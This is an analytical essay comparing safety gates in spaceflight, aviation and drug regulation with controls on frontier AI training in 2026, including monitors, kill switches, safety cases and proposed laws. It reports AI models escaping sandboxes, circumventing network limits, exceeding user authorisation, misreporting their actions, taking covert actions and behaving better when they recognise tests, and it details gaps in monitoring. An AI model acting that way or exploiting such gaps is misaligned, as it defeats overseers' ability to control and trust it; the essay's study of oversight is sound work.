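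She calls what happened the "normalization of deviance", a gradual process in which people come to accept what they once considered a fault. Engineers had not predicted any damage to the booster seals. When a flight came back with damaged seals, they treated the damage as an increased risk, looked for the cause, fixed it and then classified the risk as acceptable. Most flights had no damage, so each incident looked like a separate problem. Engineers judged each new incident against the damage they had already accepted.

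Reviewers from outside the booster team questioned its work aggressively, but with 60 million parts in a shuttle, they could challenge only what the team showed them. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA managers found errors in the charts behind Thiokol's advice to wait, and the engineers believed they lacked the data to convince NASA. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with seal damage for every launch and found a clear link. The gate was meant to require proof that a launch was safe, but in effect it had required proof that this one was dangerous. The NRC's inspector general made the same complaint about Davis-Besse.

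Vaughan may be too generous to the managers. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds her account mostly persuasive but objects that following the rules does not prove good faith. He also notes that she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest. A contractor may hesitate to contradict its customer, and NASA reacted harshly when Thiokol did. The Presidential Commission had also found that NASA played down the joint problems in briefings and reports. If Meiksins is right, Thiokol's dependence on NASA caused some of the damage that Vaughan attributes to habit and structure.

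If Vaughan is right, the threat of punishment would have had little effect, because people who believe they are following the rules do not expect a penalty. The crews at Minot and Tokaimura probably did not think of themselves as rule-breakers either. Vaughan still thinks organisations should be held accountable for the harm they do, but she puts more hope in regulators who visit often and may notice what insiders take for granted.

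The 737 MAX and *Challenger* also expose a gap in the list, which covers whether a reviewer can refuse but not whether she learns enough to see a reason to. A sixth condition would be that she has evidence not selected by the people seeking approval. Ranbaxy's false test records and the screen that misled all the Revlon approvers also support adding it. But if the list is amended to fit the 737 MAX and *Challenger*, those cases can't count as successful predictions. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after foam struck its wing, isn't a clean test either. The investigators' findings echoed those on *Challenger*, but Vaughan was one of the investigators, so the two sets of findings aren't fully independent.

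### What failures can prove

Nearly everything known about these gates comes from investigations of disasters, because nobody holds an inquiry when a gate works, such as when a Qualified Person refuses a batch. This makes causes hard to identify. If nine out of ten aircraft programmes were under schedule pressure, investigators would find that pressure in about nine out of ten crash investigations even if it had no effect. To learn whether it matters, they would also have to look for it in programmes that produced safe aircraft. Similarly, the House committee examined delegation only at Boeing, so it could not compare Boeing with other manufacturers.

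Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Vaughan found that signals which seemed undeniable after the *Challenger* disaster had looked weak, mixed or routine to the engineers before it.

A clean record is also weak evidence when disasters are rare. Managers who took comfort from the 24 safe shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster were relying on very little data. Even if every flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, there would have been about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

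Gates also tend to arrive with other reforms. The 1962 drug amendments changed several rules at once, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Iliev's study is unusual because the companies on either side of the threshold were subject to most of the same law and differed mainly in whether they had to comply with section 404. The evidence for the other four conditions includes no comparison that good.

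### Measuring a gate before it fails

Auditors distinguish between a control's design (whether it would work if people followed it) and its operation (whether they do follow it). A legal commentary published by Mondaq applies this distinction to company policies that promise human review of AI outputs. Neither such a promise nor a log with "approved" beside a reviewer's name establishes who actually reviews the output, what that person sees, how long they have, or whether they can reject it without penalty.

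A gate that people skip needs a different repair from one that is badly designed. At Minot the procedure was sound, but the crews skipped it. With valsartan, a Qualified Person could follow the procedure exactly and still release contaminated tablets, because the specification did not cover the contaminant. By Vaughan's account, NASA likewise followed its rules when it launched *Challenger*. Boeing's description of MCAS points to another design fault, a gate that applies extra scrutiny to new systems but lets the applicant decide which systems count as new.

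Timing each decision is an easy way to check how a gate is operating. At Minot, timing the shelter crew's work could have shown that they left too soon, without anyone watching them. A reviewer with 300 items to clear in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Too little time is good evidence that no proper check took place, but a reviewer who spends long enough may still check badly.

An organisation can also count how often managers overrule a refusal and how often they waive a rule. Each count needs to be compared with the total number of refusals, or of cases where the rule applied. Mulloy waived the seal constraint for all six flights, so it stopped none of them. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their experts, but not how many of the experts' objections stood, so the override rate is unclear. Staff surveys can reveal pressure that these counts miss.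 Boeing surveyed its representatives almost two years before the first crash.

Refusal rates are harder to interpret. If a reviewer refuses 9 of 1,000 submissions, nearly all the work may be sound, or she may be missing most of the faults. Planted errors can help to tell which. Suppose she rarely refuses sound work. If she catches 90 of 100 planted faults, there were probably about 10 real faults, of which she missed one. If she catches only 30, there were probably about 30 real faults, of which she missed 21. The test has to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted faults has a measured rate of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

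Any of these measures can become misleading if careers depend on it, as the test scores at Malmstrom did. A reviewer who needs more refusals on her record can find something trivial to refuse. Planted errors also test only for faults somebody has thought of. A laboratory that planted weak samples of heparin could have caught every one and still passed the contaminated batches.

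## Gates on AI training as of December 2026

Most gates on AI training are less than six months old, so their record of refusals and waivers is short. The companies that train the models set up nearly all of these gates. OpenAI has described its gates in the most detail, after its agents repeatedly escaped their test environments or broke into other organisations' systems in the summer and autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which disclosed similar breaches, has announced a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.

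### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's oldest gate depends on what a model can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, computer hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to such harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

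Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve the recommendations or overrule them, as FAA managers overruled their experts on the 737 MAX. A board committee oversees management's decisions and can step in. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that this committee was given the power to delay releases.

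In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dated from 2023.

The company now also requires every frontier model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next of three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The review covers both the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out these stages on 18 November. In the research stage, a model trains and runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without live internet access.

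The step into internal deployment matters most for control of training because a model gets much more freedom there. It may then reach the wider internet, the staff's chat system, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI had already put a gate at this step for one model, Astra. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes a mandatory evaluation of Astra's alignment (whether it acts as its makers intend) before wider use inside the company.

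On paper this is stricter than drug trials, where the FDA does not formally approve the move from one phase to the next. But the FDA is a separate body with a legal duty to judge the evidence. OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. It does not say who makes the ordinary decisions or which ones reach the group.

A review also cannot catch faults that its tests do not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a few employees were using a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Limited use exposed the problem while few people had access, as a Phase 1 trial is meant to do.

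### Safety cases for training runs

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that work towards a safety case for each frontier run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

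Much of the advice concerns the evidence. Staff and agents should search the training tasks for ways to score well by cheating, and adjust the graders to penalise them. Developers should limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block the run if the model exceeds those limits. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can edit them later. Such storage would have made it harder for Ranbaxy to rewrite the record of its stability tests.

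The guidelines also name the approvers, whom Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* as the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. If all three must agree, each has a veto. Mowshowitz would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all at one level of management. His concern seems right, because two of the three lead research and have their own reasons to want the run to succeed. The guidelines also provide for pre-mortems, in which people with doubts describe beforehand how a run might go wrong. With such a record, NASA's top managers might have learned of the Thiokol engineers' doubts about *Challenger*.

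*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. This makes it harder to start a job without approval, but it does not settle how strong the safety argument must be. Until OpenAI finishes the framework meant to codify its practice, a two-page memo and a full engineering analysis could both count as approved safety cases.

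| OpenAI's measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety review before internal and before external deployment | Described as current practice in November |
| Approved safety case for research jobs that use agents | Required by November |
| Pause if staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Expected of staff since August |
| Approval of a run by three senior leaders | In the September guidelines, which OpenAI expects to revise |
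| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | Aspiration |

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They do not cover deployment, inside the company or outside it.

### From an alert to a stopped run

A gate at the start of a run cannot deal with what the model learns during it, so OpenAI also has rules for stopping a run in progress. Since August, automated classifiers have inspected the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the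 monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

The 30-minute rule rightly defaults to a pause when there is uncertainty. Its first known test, on 20 September, was not encouraging. A model in training got around its network restrictions, and the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30 minutes began with that alert, staff overran the limit by about two hours. They may have needed time to escalate the alert first, but the model kept running in the meantime.

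In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room rejects further requests, and the model produces no more output for that job. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

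If Control Room breaks down, the models stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered frontier research in November and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. A researcher in a hurry therefore can't simply skip the check the way the shelter crew at Minot skipped theirs, which makes Control Room more like the coded lock on a nuclear weapon than a signature on a form.

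The 35 seconds are counted from when someone decides to stop the job. In September the delay came before that decision, while the run continued after the alert. OpenAI has partly addressed this by letting the monitor, itself an AI model, order a stop. This protection depends on the monitor noticing the fault, and two models may overlook the same things.

### What the gates have stopped

OpenAI's gates have held up major work. In August the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. It resumed that run on 28 August. After the September escape it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports, and started again on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

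Both pauses followed failures that OpenAI's existing controls had allowed, so they show more about the company's readiness to react than about its gates. The smaller runs in August are closer to what a gate should do, because the company wanted evidence before increasing the exposure.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example. OpenAI had nearly finished this model and planned to release it in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. The tests showed that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised and to misreport what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

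Still, a model that misleads its users is also a bad product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the decision to the normal course of business, and Mowshowitz reports that the company hopes to train further models from the same base. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but its safety staff did not trust.

In its largest refusal to proceed, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company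 also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when it is satisfied. But the delay appeared in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October, where a false statement would expose the company to legal action, so even this critic accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The pause in releases was narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

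### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The gate applies to the use of a model to build its successor, which is the hardest step to define.

A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times said that Anthropic "will adopt" the wait, and no account of the announcement names a model that the rule has already held back. The wait is therefore best understood as a commitment about the next model that advances the frontier. Amodei described his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

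The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one (14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7), so they lose about 2.3 days. If the new model made them five times as fast, they would lose 11.2 days. The delay is therefore short while models help modestly and grows as they take over more of the work, which is sensible for a rule against runaway self-improvement. However, it can never exceed 14 days.

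Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a model much more capable than those before it, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Safety work would again be exempt. By the same arithmetic, a 90-day wait would set progress back by 15 days at a 20% speed-up and by 72 days at a fivefold one.

A waiting period differs from a gate because it ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned anything. It gives evaluators time to find a reason to object, much as staggered dosing gives doctors time to see a reaction in the first volunteer. It protects only if somebody examines the model during the wait and can extend it. Under Anthropic's rule, the company decides whether to extend it.

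The exemption is another weak point because an engineer could honestly describe the same project as safety work or capability work. For example, a better method for checking a model's reasoning can also make the model reason better. Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore, unlike a block in the software. Control Room shows that a company can build such a block. Anthropic could block any project not on an approved list from using the new model's output, but someone would still have to decide which projects belong on the list.

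### Promises that depend on rivals

An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies, and all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic, one of the three, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

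OpenAI's framework has included a similar exception since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

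The argument for such exceptions is much weaker for training than for release. If anyone can already get a dangerous capability from another company, one developer that withholds it protects few people and may hand the market to the least careful firm. But a rival's reckless product does not make it safer for OpenAI to run a badly contained model on its own computers. The exceptions also let each company justify its conduct by citing another's, when a gate has to withstand pressure from rivals. OpenAI must at least announce when it uses its exception, so outsiders could count how often it does.

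Both companies have since acted more strictly than these texts require. Anthropic delayed pretraining although its competitors did not promise to do the same, and OpenAI paused despite what it describes as a competitive disadvantage. Voluntary delays are easier to abandon than written rules, though Anthropic also abandoned a written rule in 2026.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's published policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan may or may not stop the model from moving on. In September 2025 the company extended its safety-case reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

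Meta's February 2025 framework requires the company to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of the listed catastrophes and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. Meta's own leaders decide whether a model meets these conditions.

xAI set numerical limits in August 2025, which makes its gate easier to judge. One limit allowed a release if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. A number makes a gate checkable, but this one would have stopped very little.

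These three companies' gates mainly concern what a finished or nearly finished model can do. Unlike OpenAI's guidelines, none of the three policies specifies who must approve a reinforcement learning run.

### Outside assessors and what they may publish

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to, and would examine training as well as finished models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In October Anthropic agreed to let the nonprofit METR assess its models and safety practices.

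OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

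Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These are good claims to test because each could prove false and each bears on whether a safety case holds.

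Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

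The rule about employees could hide the kind of evidence that matters most for a gate. Pressure to approve, like the pressure Boeing's representatives reported, often leaves no document, so an assessor who heard of it from OpenAI's safety staff might be unable to publish it without the company's help. One reason for the rule is that an engineer may be mistaken or reveal a trade secret, but an anonymous survey would address much of that concern.

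Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have less access than an employee, since they receive only some of the resources that researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI still decides whether a run continues, and the most an assessor can do is examine it and write a critical report weeks or months later.

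OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

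### What the law requires

American state law requires AI developers to disclose their safety practices but does not require them to get permission before training a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and periodically send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

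This gives the framework some force, but also gives a company a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, covers externally deployed models but only some internal deployments. Anthropic likewise wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will make one submission for the law and another "for real". A lawyer might reply that a company should be free to try strict internal rules without risking a fine whenever it changes them. Both can be right, and the law ends up enforcing the weaker document.

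New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI supports it, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and Lehane hopes the states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt. In September the company also endorsed California's SB 813, which would set up a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405, which would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Financial auditors have had such rules for decades, and without them a developer can hire whichever assessor is easiest to satisfy.

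The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. These powers let the Commission refuse a model, but it normally uses them on models already on sale. A company in California does not need the Commission's consent to start a training run.

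Courts could also refuse to let training proceed. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz reports doubts about whether the case can survive constitutional free speech protections. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents of lost control. A judge who granted an order like the one Florida requested could stop training altogether, but would have to act on evidence of past harm and without a regulator's technical staff.

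Outsiders can currently inspect, publish, fine and sue, and in Europe they can take a model off the market. No outside body in the United States or the EU has to agree before a developer begins a frontier training run or lets a new model work on its successor. Of the conditions that made older gates last, AI training most clearly lacks outside enforcement.

### Proposals for a legal gate

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes that frontier companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposes requiring embedded evaluators, along the lines of bank supervision, and banning the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless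 safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for these thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

A power to block is weaker than a requirement to consent. If regulators must find an unacceptable risk before they act, the default favours the developer, as it favoured the owner of Davis-Besse. The first human test of a drug has the same default, but the FDA can impose a hold simply because the application contains too little information. A law on AI training could also let regulators block training for that reason, and this power would matter more than the exact length of a waiting period.

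Amodei would leave states free to adopt stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but suspects companies could game the required risk reports fairly easily, since nobody has settled who decides whether a report is good enough.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want common standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and would raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grows. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the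 limits and what role governments would play.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Beijing scientists' statement did in 2024, but its measure is a difficulty. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gives to the actual next fragment of text. A model that gives every actual next fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

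Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity values. One reason is that their models split text into fragments differently. Suppose two models each give the word "gatekeeper" a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single fragment, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The other splits it into "gate" and "keeper" and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, although its prediction is no better. A regulator could correct for this by measuring the penalty per letter on the same hidden text, but would need access to every company's model.

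Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable during reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI has built most of its own gates, without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time to encourage a common measure, but it calculated the values on its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

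Some critics consider any such threshold too lenient. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes companies can build them safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not specify what evidence would persuade it.

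## Where the comparisons with AI training fail

A regulator with power to block an AI model would resemble the FDA, which can block a drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define "approval regulation" as required testing combined with a veto, so that the regulator uses the test results to decide whether a company may go on. This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, knows roughly which harms to look for, observes the tests, and can usually catch anyone who sells an unapproved drug. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that these conditions hold yet for the most capable AI models.

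### What counts as one product

A drug is a molecule with a fixed structure, so the thousandth patient takes the same substance as the first. An AI model can keep its name but change when engineers train it on a little extra data or connect it to new tools, and either step may make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would struggle to decide when a changed model needs new approval, and whether a report of harm from one version applies to another.

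Some laws set thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). But training methods improve, and Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, so a model with the same abilities would fall below the threshold.

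Drug regulators have also had to decide which changes need new approval. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan of future changes to a medical device, including one that uses AI, so that the maker needs new approval only for changes outside the plan. The decision is also easier when the gate applies to a step instead of a product, because a developer starts a training run, or gives a model access to the internet, at a definite moment that its own computers record.

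### Harms nobody has listed

Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and how often to expect it. For AI, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

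Very rare harms are hard to rule out even when someone has thought of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year on the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low, a developer would need about 30 million system-years of operation without such an event (3 ÷ 10⁻⁷). The developer therefore has to argue indirectly, for example that the model lacks the skills to cause such an event.

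Drug regulators also face harms they did not foresee, as with thalidomide and the antibody tested at Northwick Park. They limit the damage by having drugs tested on a few people first. This works because a drug that injures one volunteer does not spread to others. An AI agent that escapes from a test could reach computers anywhere, so even a small test could cause widespread harm. Vaccines and other biological products can also carry a risk of spread, but infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs.

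This uncertainty matters when a law sets what the government must prove. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. An official with strong doubts about some other danger could not use this power. Nor could the government block a model because it lacked information, which is a ground for putting a drug trial on hold.

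### What approval could still do

According to Carpenter and Ezell, the two main obstacles to approval regulation for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think regulators might overcome both in time.

A veto gives a company a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to use methods the regulator trusts. That incentive weakens once a product is on sale. Companies made 85 commitments to run further studies on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. A company with more products in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, and AI developers nearly always have another model in development.

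A regulator could also require approval earlier, before anyone starts a large training run, makes certain later changes to a model, or operates a data centre that trains and stores regulated models. Large runs need so many chips that the companies supplying the computing power may notice them even if the developer doesn't report them. Smaller runs would be harder to detect.

Congress could begin with registration and reporting, and add a veto when the tests improve. American drug law developed roughly this way. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs but not block new ones, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if a regulator learns gradually, the most severe harm might come before it has learned enough.

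### No agreed specification for a model's values

A Qualified Person certifies that a batch of tablets meets a specification. An AI developer might want someone to certify that a model has good values, but there is no agreement on what those values are or how to measure them. The certifier could check only that staff had followed the company's procedures, and the valsartan case showed that this gives little protection when the specification omits the danger.

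OpenAI has written a *Model Spec* and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, but each company can rewrite its own document whenever it likes, and the principles can conflict. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios that set one principle against another. Twelve leading models responded in substantially different ways in over 70,000 of them. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between companies, but the researchers also found instructions that conflicted or left too much open to interpretation. In drug development, the equivalent would be two laboratories measuring the same tablet and disagreeing about whether it passed.

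Some useful certificates need no theory of good values. An engineer can compare short codes calculated from the weight files to confirm that the weights about to be deployed are exactly the ones evaluators tested. She can also confirm that the training run used only approved data and graders. The nuclear two-person rule depends even less on a full specification, because the second person only has to recognise a wrong act. People who disagree about what a model should value can still agree that it should not switch off its own monitoring.

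A safety case needs no fixed specification, because reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. However, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. They also cite critics who say that safety cases can give false assurance, since a good one is very hard to write or review.

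### Endpoints and control groups

Researchers in a drug trial choose an endpoint in advance, such as deaths within two years, and compare patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't. An AI developer can't use a catastrophe as an endpoint, so it has to measure something milder that might predict one, such as how often a model hides what it has done. Drug companies also rely on such surrogates, which can be badly misleading. Some heart-rhythm drugs used in the 1980s suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths among patients who had had heart attacks.

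Control groups are easier to arrange for AI than for medicine. A developer can give a model the same task thousands of times before and after a change in its training, but a doctor cannot return a patient to their original condition and try the other treatment.

OpenAI and Apollo Research compared OpenAI's o3 model before and after training it not to take covert actions, such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules. In September 2025, they reported that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that it took fewer covert actions when it believed it was in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, which makes the drop less impressive than it would be in a drug trial.

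### Models that recognise a test

A pill has the same effect on the body whether or not anyone is running a trial, but a model may behave better when it detects a test. More testing does not correct for this. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. Evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.6% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%). Running a hundred times as many tests would make that measurement more precise but bring it no closer to 5%. A second trial by another laboratory would not help either if the model recognised that one too.

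In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Shown one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. That September, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so that figure is probably a minimum.

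By February 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was interfering with outside reviews. Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise evaluations. It also measures how easily models recognise each test, so evaluators could use it to drop or rewrite the most obvious ones.

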